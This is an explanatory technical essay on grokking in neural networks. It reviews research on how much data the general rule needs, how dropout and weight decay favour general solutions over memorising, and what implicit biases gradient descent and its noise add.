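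Many other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. One run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million, before its parameter norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the general circuit, and that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more time. The six cases are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting balance between the two solutions than ungrokking is of a threshold.

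The threshold also depends on where training starts. One network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach 70% test accuracy, while networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with half as many. Varma and colleagues found that, on small datasets, the networks that had already grokked always ended with lower training loss than those started from random weights. The randomly started networks had got stuck in a worse solution, much as a memorising network can in the product model. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification.

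### Other amounts of data and other primes

Nanda and colleagues varied both the share of the table used for training and the modulus:

| Modulus | Share of table | Training sums | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10% or 20% | 1,277 or 2,554 | 1 | No grokking in 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | 1 | Grokking, sooner with more data |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,661 or more | 1 | Immediate generalisation |
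| 53 | 30% | 843 | 1 | Never generalised |
| 53 | 30% | 843 | 5 | Grokking |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | 8,040 or 16,080 | 1 | Never generalised |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | 1 | Immediate generalisation |
| 401 | 30% | 48,240 | 0.3 to 8 | Immediate generalisation |

All the networks in the table that generalised used the trigonometric method. At modulus 113, they used between two and five frequencies, and this number didn't increase as the share of the table used for training rose from 40% to 90%. This supports the assumption that a general solution doesn't have to grow with the data.

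Varma and colleagues got full generalisation from 1,532 sums, but it took about 18 million epochs. The failure at modulus 113 with 20% of the table, or 2,554 sums, therefore doesn't mean that 2,554 is below the critical size.

The change from grokking to immediate generalisation is a different kind of threshold, because it depends on which solution the network learns faster, not on which is more efficient in the end. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the speeds of memorising and generalising separately for transformers of many sizes learning modular division from half of the table. They measured memorising speed by timing how long a network took to fit the same number of random labels, and generalising speed by timing how long it took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions.

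Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had room to memorise all the training data. Larger networks memorised faster, and grokking began near the size at which memorising and generalising took equally long, though the predicted size was typically about 48% too large. Song and Ye extrapolated from primes up to 139 and predicted that no network size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. They still found sizes that grokked in all ten runs at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. This may explain why Nanda and colleagues couldn't produce grokking at modulus 401, where memorising tens of thousands of sums takes longer than learning the rule. The time to generalise isn't a clean measure, however, since a network may also be memorising while it learns the rule.

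In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) compared how fast a single network generalises with how fast it memorises. They trained transformers to fill in the table of scores used to align two short DNA strings, and ended each answer with four random bits that the network had to memorise. With little data, the network learned both at similar speeds, but with more data it got the whole 36-entry table right before it got the four bits right.

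### Does stronger decay move the threshold?

The runs at modulus 53 seem to contradict Varma and colleagues, whose theory predicts that the strength of weight decay doesn't affect the critical size. With the same 843 sums, the networks never generalised at a decay of 1 but grokked at 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising so few sums incurs only a small weight penalty, and that only strong decay favours the general solution. But stronger decay multiplies the penalty on both solutions by the same factor, as in the invented example.

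Their suggestion could still be right if the squared weight norms of the memorising and general circuits depended differently on the size of the logits, because stronger decay leads to smaller logits. In the product model, halving the output reduces the squared weight norm of a one-factor memorising circuit to a quarter, but that of a three-factor general circuit only to 63%. Stronger decay would then favour memorising, which is the opposite of what happened.

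More likely, the networks with weaker decay needed longer training. The drift's timescale, 1/(ηλ), is one-fifth as long at a decay of 5 as at 1, so the same number of epochs allows five times as much drift. Near the critical size, where grokking can take millions of epochs, this difference could determine whether a network groks before the run ends.

Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking at modulus 113. They report 3,000 epochs for a decay of 0.3 and 20,000 for a decay of 3, but these figures contradict this finding and appear to be swapped. If they are, grokking took between 5 and 10 of these units at all three decay strengths they tested.

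The two results are compatible because the experiments started from different weights. Varma and colleagues tested the effect of decay on networks that had already grokked, so they measured where training ends up. Nanda and colleagues started from random weights, so their result also depends on how long a network takes to get there. A direct test would take a network that grokked modulo 53 with a decay of 5 and continue training it on the same 843 sums with a decay of 1. If it went back to memorising, the strength of decay would affect the threshold after all.

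### How many sums the rule needs

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, derived how the number of examples needed to learn modular addition grows with the modulus p. They analysed a two-layer network whose neurons square their input, the kind Gromov used. Early in training, such a network can behave like a linear model with fixed features, as in the theory of Lyu and colleagues. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that such a model can't predict the addition table well unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all p² sums.

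The reason is symmetry. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so shuffling the symbols makes the task neither easier nor harder. Features chosen before training would have to work equally well for every shuffled version of the table, and no fixed set of features can do that from a small share of the data. The features can still be good enough to fit the training sums, so the network overfits. (The proof concerns squared error, and whether the network must also choose wrong answers is still open.)

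Once the features can change, the network needs far fewer examples. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that about p^(5/3) sums are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the network separates right answers from wrong ones by nearly the largest possible margin for the size of its largest weight. In terms of the crossing argument, with that many sums no memorising solution is nearly as efficient as the general one, when efficiency is measured by the largest weight instead of the parameter norm. Mohamadi and colleagues chose the largest weight because other theoretical work suggests that Adam and AdamW implicitly limit it.

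If the required number of sums grows as p^(5/3), the required share of the table shrinks as p^(−1/3). At modulus 113, Nanda and colleagues' networks needed between 20% and 30% of the table to generalise in the time allowed. Scaling this range gives 26% to 39% at modulus 53 and 13% to 20% at modulus 401. Both ranges fit the experiments. At 53, 30% of the table was enough only with stronger decay, and at 401 the networks failed with 10% and succeeded with 20%. The match may be partly coincidence, because the theorem covers a different network, leaves out constants and shows only how much data is sufficient.

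### Help from a trained network

A network can generalise from fewer examples if it also learns from another network. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a teacher until it grokked addition or subtraction modulo 113. They then trained a student on the same operation modulo 107, both to give the right answers and to match the teacher's probabilities. With 20% of the table as training data, students with a teacher generalised quickly, even without weight decay, while those without one didn't generalise in 30,000 steps. The parameter norm of the students with a teacher rose.

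The paper describes generalisation as impossible without help when a network has 25% of the table or less. That claim is too strong, since 25% of this table is about 2,860 sums, and Varma and colleagues' networks generalised from fewer, given enough time. The students also had more information than their own examples provided, because the teacher had learned from 35% of another table. So the experiment doesn't refute the crossing argument. It also provides little evidence about whether unaided networks need weight decay, since matching the teacher may itself favour the general solution.

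It isn't clear what the teacher passed on. Its waves repeat every 113 steps and the student needs waves that repeat every 107, so the student can't simply copy them. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi used the teacher's output at the plus or minus sign, which comes before the modulus in the input, to encourage the student to learn something common to both tasks.

### When every example is new

Memorising helps only if examples repeat. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add new random five-digit numbers at every step. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so the network almost never saw the same pair twice. Training loss and test loss fell together, with separate drops as the network learned different digits of the answer. When the researchers restricted the training data to 700 fixed sums, the network grokked.

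They found the same contrast in a simpler task, in which the network read a sequence of numbers from 0 to 19 and had to output the only one that was 10 or more. When the network saw new sequences at every step, training and test loss dropped sharply together. It grokked only when it trained on a fixed set of sequences.

If every training example is new, the network can't do better on seen examples than on unseen ones, so grokking disappears. The loss still drops suddenly because the parts of the circuit still have to line up. Weight decay has no memorised answers to remove in this case.

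When examples don't repeat, memorising them is no longer an alternative to learning the rule, so "enough data" means enough examples for training to find the rule. For sparse parity, that number depends mainly on how many examples it takes to detect the faint signal in the first gradient. Language models fall between the two cases because only some of their training text repeats.

More distinct examples don't always make learning faster, either. In the DNA task, So and colleagues found that networks needed the fewest training steps at an intermediate dataset size. They studied a possible reason in a task where each cell in a row becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. When 0s and 1s are equally likely, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the cell. But in a small random sample, one neighbour can be slightly informative by chance, which gives the network an easier place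 to start, as in the staircase functions. These chance patterns fade as the sample grows. When they made single neighbours informative in large datasets, by using starting rows with more 1s than 0s, the networks learned the rule in fewer steps, even when tested on ordinary rows.

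## How dropout acts on solutions with many parts

It is puzzling that Chan's list includes dropout, because removing neurons at random should harm a solution that needs all its parts. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) recounts that Srivastava and colleagues introduced dropout in 2014 to break up "co-adaptation", in which neurons come to rely on one another. They were inspired by sexual reproduction, which gives genes new partners in every generation.

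### The penalty on relying on one neuron

Suppose an output is the sum of contributions c₁ to c_n from n neurons. At each training step, dropout removes each neuron with probability p and multiplies the remaining contributions by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average output the same. Each contribution c_i is then either 0 or c_i/(1 − p), so its variance is c_i²·p/(1 − p). The neurons drop out independently, so their variances add up. With a squared error, the average loss is

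(error without dropout)² + p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + … + c_n²).

*An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (Cavazza, Lane and colleagues, 2017) proves the equivalent formula for a model that represents a matrix as the product of two smaller ones.

If n neurons share a signal s equally, each contributes s/n and the penalty is p/(1 − p) × s²/n. At p = 0.5, the penalty is s² if one neuron carries the signal and s²/100 if a hundred neurons share it, so dropout favours redundancy. Mianjy and colleagues prove that in a linear network with one hidden layer, the solution with the lowest dropout loss gives every hidden neuron the same influence.

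This penalty depends only on what each neuron contributes, whereas weight decay penalizes large weights. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2016) proves that scaling one layer of a deep ReLU network up and another down by the same factor leaves the dropout penalty unchanged. The efficiency argument of Varma and colleagues therefore doesn't directly apply to dropout, because a small parameter norm doesn't by itself give a solution a low dropout penalty.

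### Chains and groups

A circuit with several stages looks much more vulnerable. If it has one neuron in each of three layers, all three survive in only one step out of eight on average at p = 0.5. The output is then eight times its normal size s, and in the other steps it is zero. This gives a variance of 7s², so the network does best by producing only an eighth of the target.

The picture changes if each layer has a group of n identical neurons, all connected to the whole of the next group. A calculation in Helmbold and Long then gives, for K layers at p = 0.5,

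penalty = s² × ((1 + 1/n)^K − 1).

| Neurons per layer | Penalty with three layers | Best output, as a share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7s² | 13% |
| 2 | 2.4s² | 30% |
| 10 | 0.33s² | 75% |
| 100 | 0.03s² | 97% |

Ten separate chains of three neurons would have a dropout penalty of 0.7s², about twice that of three connected groups of ten, because dropping one neuron in a chain also makes the other two useless.

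Dropout penalises reliance on single neurons but not agreement between groups of them, which largely explains how it can favour solutions that need many parts to line up. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, 44 neurons worked at frequency 14. If they contributed equally, removing half of them at random would typically change the strength of the wave at that frequency by about 15%. The output map would still have to match the frequency that the neurons produce, and dropout doesn't loosen that requirement.

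However, dropout penalizes a circuit with only one neuron per stage much more heavily than weight decay does. With K stages and an output of 1, the dropout penalty is 2^K − 1, while the smallest possible sum of squared weights in the product model is K. For five stages, these values are 31 and 5.

Dropout can even make neurons depend on one another. Helmbold and Long consider a network with two inputs that must output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when both are 0. They apply dropout to the inputs too, so a plain sum of the inputs would vary from step to step. The network can avoid most of this variation with pairs of hidden neurons. When both inputs are 1, one neuron in each pair fires if the first input survives dropout and the other fires if only the second survives, so exactly one fires unless both inputs are dropped.

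The second neuron needs a negative weight from the first input, even though larger inputs should only raise the answer. Helmbold and Long prove that in wide enough networks, every solution with the lowest dropout loss uses negative weights. With negative weights the loss can fall to about 0.1, but without them it can't go below 0.125. Each neuron in the pair is useful because of what the other does, which is the co-adaptation that dropout was supposed to prevent.

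### Many neurons, few directions

In linear networks, dropout favours layers that have many active neurons but pass signals along only a few independent directions. A solution can therefore be simple even when it spreads a signal over many neurons.

For one hidden layer of n neurons, Mianjy and colleagues show that the smallest possible penalty for a given input-output matrix is

p/(1 − p) × (nuclear norm)²/n,

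where the nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths of the matrix's independent directions (its singular values). Compare a matrix that has one direction of strength 1 with one that has ten equally strong directions and the same sum of squares. The nuclear norm of the second is about 3.2, so its penalty is ten times as large. Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extend the result to deeper linear networks. In layers of equal width, and at p = 0.5, the squared nuclear norm gets the same multiplier as s² in the formula for groups.

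In wide networks, however, dropout only weakly favours using few directions. Cavazza, Lane and colleagues point out that copying every neuron, with suitably smaller weights, halves the penalty without changing the output. A fixed dropout rate therefore doesn't limit the number of neurons. In *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues, 2017), the dropout rate has to rise with the model's width to keep the penalty on directions from fading.

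Mianjy and Arora's theorem implies that the effect of dropout depends strongly on width. In a linear network with three hidden layers of two neurons each and p = 0.5, the best solution discards every direction except the strongest if the others are less than about 70% as strong. With a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, it does so only if the others are less than about 0.2% as strong.

The modular addition circuit has at least 433 neurons and about ten directions in the output map, which is the shape that dropout favours in these linear models. But with that many neurons, the redundancy probably matters more than the small number of directions. The theorems assume squared error and no ReLUs, so they are only a guide to what happens in a transformer.

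### Why memorising should cost more

Dropout favours the general solution only if memorising is less redundant. A rough calculation suggests that it is, at least once there is enough data. Suppose a network with 1,000 neurons is trained with dropout at p = 0.5 and stores each training answer in its own group of neurons. With 10 examples, each answer has 100 neurons and a penalty of s²/100. With 100 examples, each answer has 10 neurons and a penalty of s²/10. A rule that uses all 1,000 neurons on every input has a penalty of s²/1,000, however many examples there are.

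The same crossing argument applies here, with redundancy in place of the parameter norm. The numbers are only illustrative, because real networks share neurons between memorised examples.

*To grok or not to grok* (2023), by Doshi and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence. They trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones. The network could fit the wrong labels only by memorising them, while it learned the rule from the rest. They could identify the memorising neurons, and when they removed these from a trained network, it generalised perfectly.

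In networks trained on a mix of correct and incorrect labels, dropout and weight decay both reduced the number of memorising neurons. The networks then ignored the incorrect labels and generalised perfectly. BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's activity using statistics of the current batch, had the same result, but it shrank the memorising neurons' output rather than reducing their number. So dropout can favour the rule over memorising in a real network. The experiment is weaker evidence about the long delay in grokking, because these networks had to fit both kinds of label at the same time.

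### The penalty and the noise

The calculations so far average the loss over every set of neurons that dropout might remove. Each training step uses only one random choice, which adds noise to the gradient. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) separated the effect of this noise from the effect of dropout on the average loss in small language models.

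Wei and colleagues averaged the loss over several random choices of which units to drop at each training step. This makes the gradient less noisy but doesn't change the average loss, including the penalty that dropout adds to it. The models did much worse on new text as the number of choices increased, so the penalty alone doesn't explain dropout's benefit. Even with 32 choices, they overfitted less than models without dropout, so the penalty helped too. When the researchers used four choices and added artificial noise to replace what averaging had removed, the models did as well as with ordinary dropout.

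A complete account of dropout in grokking would therefore need both effects, but the redundancy calculation covers only the first. Dropout noise resembles the noise from small batches in SGD, so adding dropout to full-batch training also adds a kind of sampling noise.

Wei and colleagues also derived an approximation to the penalty for cross-entropy. It puts most weight on answers the model is unsure about. An answer with predicted probability q gets a weight of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at q = 0.99. If the approximation holds after memorisation, the penalty nearly disappears on training examples the network already answers confidently. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights regardless. This might be one reason dropout takes longer to produce grokking, although the approximation assumes that removing neurons changes the output only a little.

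### Dropout in place of weight decay

Nanda and colleagues tested dropout on addition modulo 113. They switched off weight decay and applied dropout to the 512 ReLU neurons at rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with three runs at each rate. All three runs grokked at 0.2 and at 0.5, apparently after much longer training than with weight decay. They report no success at 0.8. No run with an L1 penalty grokked at any of the three strengths tested.

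The dropout networks used more frequencies, and their embeddings were much less concentrated on a few of them. The Gini coefficient in the table measures this concentration. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few dominate.

| Regulariser | Key frequencies | Gini coefficient of embedding | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2 to 5 | 0.62 to 0.80 | Below 0.000001 |
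| Dropout, 0.2 | 8 or 9 | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| Dropout, 0.5 | 5 to 7 | 0.20 to 0.26 | Below 0.00000001 twice, 0.02 once |

(The weight decay row covers one-layer networks trained on 40% to 90% of the table. The dropout networks trained on 30%.)

Nanda and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference: the dropout networks may not have trained for long enough, and dropout requires redundancy. If redundancy explained the extra frequencies, there should have been more of them at the higher dropout rate, but there were fewer. The trigonometric formula also fitted the logits better at 0.5, explaining 86% to 89% of their variation compared with 71% to 74% at 0.2. Unfinished training is therefore the more likely explanation for the difference between the two rates, though three runs at each rate are weak evidence.

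The test losses suggest that dropout did little to limit the logits. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the networks got 99.7% of all sums right, but their average loss was 0.215. If nearly all of that came from the 0.3% they got wrong, the loss on those sums averaged around 70, so the right answer's logit was typically about 70 below the highest one. Weight decay would have discouraged such large logits. With dropout alone, a network can keep lowering its training loss by scaling up its logits, as long as it still gets the training sums right with neurons missing.

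The experiment is also a mild test of whether dropout harms a solution with many parts. Dropout did not affect the embedding or the attention heads. It acted on only one stage of the circuit, which already had hundreds of neurons. Removing attention heads as well would be a harder test, because the network had only four.

### Do both regularisers spread computation out?

Nanda and colleagues guess that dropout and weight decay both encourage a network to spread its computation out, which the trigonometric method requires, while L1 pushes it to use few neurons. This can be checked for the simplest circuit, in which each of n neurons has one incoming and one outgoing weight and the neurons share an output s equally. Choosing the two weights as cheaply as possible gives these penalties:

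| Penalty | Formula | One neuron, s = 1 | 100 neurons, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (sum of absolute weights) | 2√(ns) | 2 | 20 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2s | 2 | 2 |
| Dropout at 0.5 | s²/n | 1 | 0.01 |

So the guess is right about dropout and L1, but the weight decay penalty here, as in any two-factor circuit, doesn't depend on how many neurons share the computation. Helmbold and Long likewise found that in two-layer networks, any part of one neuron's contribution could move to another without changing the weight penalty. In experiments by Sager and colleagues, weight decay left about a third of the neurons in one layer almost unused, which also counts against the guess.

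Weight decay does spread weights out within a single layer. If n equal inputs feed one sum, giving them equal weights produces s with the smallest squared-weight penalty, s²/n. More importantly for modular addition, weight decay penalises a wave no more than a single spike with the same sum of squares. An L1 penalty does distinguish between them. For a pattern over 113 numbers with a sum of squares of 1, the L1 penalty is 1 for a spike but up to 10.6 for a pattern spread over all the numbers. The better explanation is probably that dropout and weight decay both allow the waves that the rule needs, but only dropout favours spreading them over many neurons.

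The L1 runs, which used penalty strengths of 1, 10 and 100, may not be a fair comparison. Random guessing gives a cross-entropy of 4.73, so learning can reduce the cross-entropy by at most that much. If the penalty was the plain sum of the absolute weights, then even at strength 1 that sum would have to stay below 4.73 for learning to lower the total loss. A circuit with thousands of non-zero weights almost certainly exceeds that. The success of Notsawo and colleagues with L1 also suggests that the failure here was due more to the settings than to L1 in general.

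### Dropout as a test of redundancy

Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, used dropout to test a network at various points in training. They trained a network of 256 hidden neurons with weight decay on half of the addition table modulo 53. At each test point they froze the weights, removed neurons at random and measured test accuracy. They call the plot of accuracy against the share of neurons removed a dropout robustness curve.

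For about the first 500 epochs, test accuracy was close to zero at every dropout rate. By 1,000 epochs it had started to rise, but removing even a few neurons lowered it. By about 1,500 epochs the network had generalised, and its accuracy hardly changed at dropout rates below 0.2 and fell substantially only at around 0.5. Across 100 runs of the frozen network at a rate of 0.3, accuracy varied most during grokking and hardly at all afterwards.

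A finished general solution can therefore be robust to losing neurons even if the network never trained with dropout. That supports the distinction between neurons and groups. But it doesn't show that memorising is less robust, because a network that has only memorised gets almost no test sums right even without dropout. To compare them, Salah and Yevick would have needed the same curves for accuracy on the training sums. If memorised answers disappeared at lower dropout rates than the rule did, that would be good evidence that dropout favours the rule.

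### How much evidence there is

There is much less evidence for dropout than for weight decay. Gromov notes in a review of the early literature that various forms of regularisation speed up grokking, but a regulariser could do that without determining which solution the network learns.

Manir and Rupa tested seven strengths of weight decay in one type of network and six in another, with three runs at each strength. In the first type, the average delay fell from 220,000 steps at a decay of 0.0001 to about 25,000 at 0.001, and at 0.002 the network could no longer memorise its training data. Their transformer used no dropout. The main comparison for dropout is the nine runs by Nanda and colleagues, which covered three rates on a single task.

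Findings differ on how quickly networks generalise with dropout. Salah and Yevick credit Doshi and colleagues with finding that dropout can accelerate generalisation in ReLU networks but makes accuracy more variable, whereas Nanda and colleagues found that generalisation with dropout was slow. Both can be true if dropout is faster than no regulariser but slower than strong weight decay.

The most useful missing experiment is to repeat the ungrokking test of Varma and colleagues with dropout as the only regulariser, to see whether dropout has its own critical dataset size. If the redundancy argument is right, it should have one, and changing the dropout rate should change that size only slightly, because the rate multiplies the penalties on both solutions by about the same factor.

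## What gradient descent and its noise add

Chan lists SGD alongside weight decay and dropout. SGD adds no penalty to the loss, so any bias it has towards the general solution must come from how training moves through the possible weights. Researchers have found at least five such biases. They have different causes, and most are absent from some of the experiments in which networks grokked.

| Effect | What it needs | Once the network fits its training data |
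|---|---|---|
| Drift towards a large margin | Cross-entropy | Continues, ever more slowly |
| Penalty on large gradients | Steps of finite size; stronger with small batches | Fades |
| Drift towards flat solutions | Noise that never dies out, such as random labels | Continues |
| Collapse onto fewer neurons | Noisy gradients and large steps | Fades with the noise |
| Slingshots | Cross-entropy and an optimiser like Adam | Start only then |

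### The drift towards a large margin

Cross-entropy always falls as the margin grows, where the margin is the right answer's lead over the strongest wrong one. Gradient descent enlarges all of a network's margins by scaling up the weights, but it also slowly changes the weights' direction. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that the weights of a linear classifier with no regulariser grow forever, and that their direction approaches the one with the largest possible margin for weights of a given size.

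This happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially with its margin. Suppose one example's margin equals the norm of the weights and another's is 1.2 times the norm. At a norm of 5, the easier example pulls 37% as hard as the other. At a norm of 50, it pulls less than 0.005% as hard. Eventually only the hardest examples affect the direction of the weights, and gradient descent improves their margins.

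Reaching the largest margin takes an extremely long time. The training loss falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the gap to the largest margin shrinks only as 1/ln t. Ignoring constants, the gap left after 1,000 steps takes until step one million to halve, and until step one trillion to halve again. Soudry and colleagues point out that the classifier can therefore keep improving when its training loss is already tiny, even while its loss on new data rises.

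*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to deeper networks, such as ReLU networks without biases. Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin by the L-th power of the parameter norm, where L is the number of layers. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this ratio never decreases.

The ratio is nearly the same as efficiency, so gradient descent on cross-entropy favours efficient solutions even without weight decay. For linear classifiers, the weights it learns end up pointing in the same direction as those learned with a weight penalty whose strength shrinks to zero.

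It also has the same limits as weight decay. Lyu and Li prove only that the final direction satisfies first-order conditions for the largest margin, so training could still end at a memorising solution that no small change improves. The general solution has the largest margin only if there is enough data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains why a large margin helps. When there are more input dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions fit the data, and standard theorems guarantee good predictions for those with a large margin.

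Lyu and Li measured the drift on images of handwritten digits. With a constant learning rate, the ratio kept rising but was still only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the ratio reached about 0.0012, and the loss dropped below 10^(−800).

The drift is probably too slow to explain most grokking that occurs without weight decay. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* reports that a network trained on modular addition without weight decay eventually generalised perfectly, though without a sharp jump. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, cite the same paper for an estimate that plain gradient descent would need about 10^100 steps. Both the result and the estimate could be right if the network that generalised took larger steps as its loss fell, as in Lyu and Li's faster run.

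None of this depends on batch noise. The original theorem covers full-batch training, and later work extended it to SGD. Adam's effect is less clear. Soudry and colleagues say that adaptive optimisers change the preference, while *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that Adam without momentum also approaches a maximum-margin solution.

### The penalty hidden in finite steps

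Gradient descent calculates the slope once and then moves in a straight line. An infinitely slow version would keep correcting its course as the slope changed. Barrett and Dherin worked out the difference in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020). To a good approximation, gradient descent with step size η follows the path that the infinitely slow version would take on a slightly different loss:

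loss + (η/4) × |g|²,

where g is the full-batch gradient. Finite steps therefore add a penalty on steep places.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived the version for small batches in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021). If an epoch consists of m batches with gradients g₁ to g_m, then SGD, averaged over the possible orders of the batches, follows

loss + (η/4) × (|g₁|² + … + |g_m|²)/m.

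Suppose a network has one weight and the data is split into two batches, with gradients 3 and −1. The full-batch gradient is 1, so full-batch training has a penalty of η/4. The average of the squared batch gradients is 5, so small-batch training has a penalty of 5η/4. The difference between 5 and 1 is the variance of the batch gradients. SGD therefore also favours weights at which the batches have similar gradients.

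This penalty could favour the rule over memorising, because examples that depend on the same circuit tend to push its weights the same way, whereas examples stored separately push in unrelated directions. The penalty can influence what a network learns while it is still fitting its data, but it has almost disappeared by the time grokking happens, thousands of steps later. With cross-entropy, the gradient on an example with margin m is roughly e^(−m), and its square is e^(−2m). At a margin of 10, these are about 0.00005 and 0.000000002.

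A model with two weights, u and v, shows what the penalty does in the meantime. If the output is uv and the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − uv)² and the penalty works out as

(η/2) × loss × (u² + v²).

This is weight decay whose strength is proportional to the loss, so it switches itself off as the model learns.

### Random labels and flat solutions

The same model shows what noise can do after the data are fitted. Every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits perfectly, but some of these solutions are flatter than others, meaning that a small change in the weights raises the loss less. The curvature of the loss, added over both directions, is u² + v², which is 2 when both weights are 1, 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). The flattest solution has equal weights, and weight decay also favours it.

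Let r be the error on the current step, the label minus uv. One step of gradient descent changes u to u + ηrv and v to v + ηru. Squaring and subtracting gives an exact result:

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

The two weights become more equal on every step that has an error, whatever the error's sign. Without noise, the error goes to zero and the imbalance stops shrinking. If the label is instead randomly 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, and the model starts at (2, 0.5) with η = 0.1, the imbalance shrinks by about 0.3% per step, and about a twentieth of it is left after 1,000 steps. The model still fits the average label, but it has moved along the curve of fitting solutions to a point close to the flattest one.

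Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved in 2019 that training with random label noise has this effect in neural networks that already fit their data. Damian, Ma and Lee extended the analysis in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021). In their analysis, the strength of the preference depends on the step size, batch size and amount of noise.

The random labels have to be redrawn at each step. If a wrong label stays fixed, as in the experiments of Doshi and colleagues, the network can memorise it like any other, and the error on that example is then zero too.

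Ordinary batch noise doesn't have the same effect under squared error. Each example's gradient is its error times the slope of the network's output, so if the network fits every example exactly, the gradient is zero for every batch. SGD then stops at whichever fitting solution it has reached.

With cross-entropy the errors never reach zero, but they become so small that their effect is negligible. At a margin of 10, the error is about 0.00005. In the two-weight model, an error of that size would take about 50 billion steps to shrink the imbalance by a factor of e. The usual grokking experiments have no random labels, so this drift can't explain why their networks generalise. Adam, however, rescales small gradients and can keep taking sizeable steps when SGD's steps would have become negligible.

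### Noise that switches neurons off

Noise can also push weights to zero, even when the average gradient would make them grow. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. On average, the weight grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies it by 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical run has shrunk it to about 0.5% of its starting value. The average still grows because the weight becomes enormous in a few runs.

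A neuron with very small weights is in this position. The gradient on its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights and vice versa, as in the product model with K = 2, so each step multiplies its size by some factor. If the average growth rate is a and the noise in that rate has variance s², the log of its size typically changes by about ηa − η²s²/2 per step. The neuron therefore shrinks towards zero if ηs² is greater than 2a. Once all its weights are zero, their gradients are zero too, so SGD can't change them.

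Chen, Kunin and colleagues call this *Stochastic Collapse* (2023). They found neurons in trained networks that had vanished or become copies of one another, and use the effect to explain why long early training at a high learning rate can help generalisation. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022), Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues describe a related process in which large steps make the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. This keeps the loss from falling and the noise from fading. The longer the bouncing lasted, the fewer features the networks used.

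A network with fewer active neurons is simpler in one sense, but it may not have the general solution. This kind of noise could also destroy the parts of a general circuit before they line up, much as strong weight decay does.

But noise can help a stuck network. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats memorising as a trap that the network eventually escapes through batch noise, which acts like a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. In one run on 25 examples, the network stayed at a solution with one active direction for about 1,500 epochs. It then moved to a solution with two, and its test error fell almost to its training error.

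The product model has a trap like this when the general circuit has three or more parts. But SGD's noise acts only imperfectly like a temperature. Dong found that it failed a standard physical test for temperature in all six ordinary settings. The theory also predicts that escape takes longer with larger batches, and that a network in a true trap never escapes under full-batch training. Many networks grok under full-batch training, so they either weren't trapped or escaped in some other way.

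### Does noise wear down narrow circuits?

The most direct argument that SGD favours general circuits comes from a forum post, *Hypothesis* by Pope (2022). Pope calls a circuit general if it gives right answers on many training examples, whether or not it works on new ones. A single attention head that stores two examples is therefore more general than two heads that store one each. Training on either example reinforces the shared head. A head that stores one example is reinforced only when that example comes up, and updates for other examples can damage it in the meantime. Broader circuits should therefore gradually replace narrower ones, until one circuit covers the whole table.

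Much of this argument doesn't depend on noise. A full-batch gradient is an average over all examples, so with 3,800 training sums, a circuit that helps with only one sum is reinforced by 1/3,800 as many examples as a circuit that helps with all of them. Small batches keep that ratio the same on average but make the reinforcement less regular. With batches of 512, a given sum comes up about once every seven or eight steps, and its circuit isn't reinforced in between.

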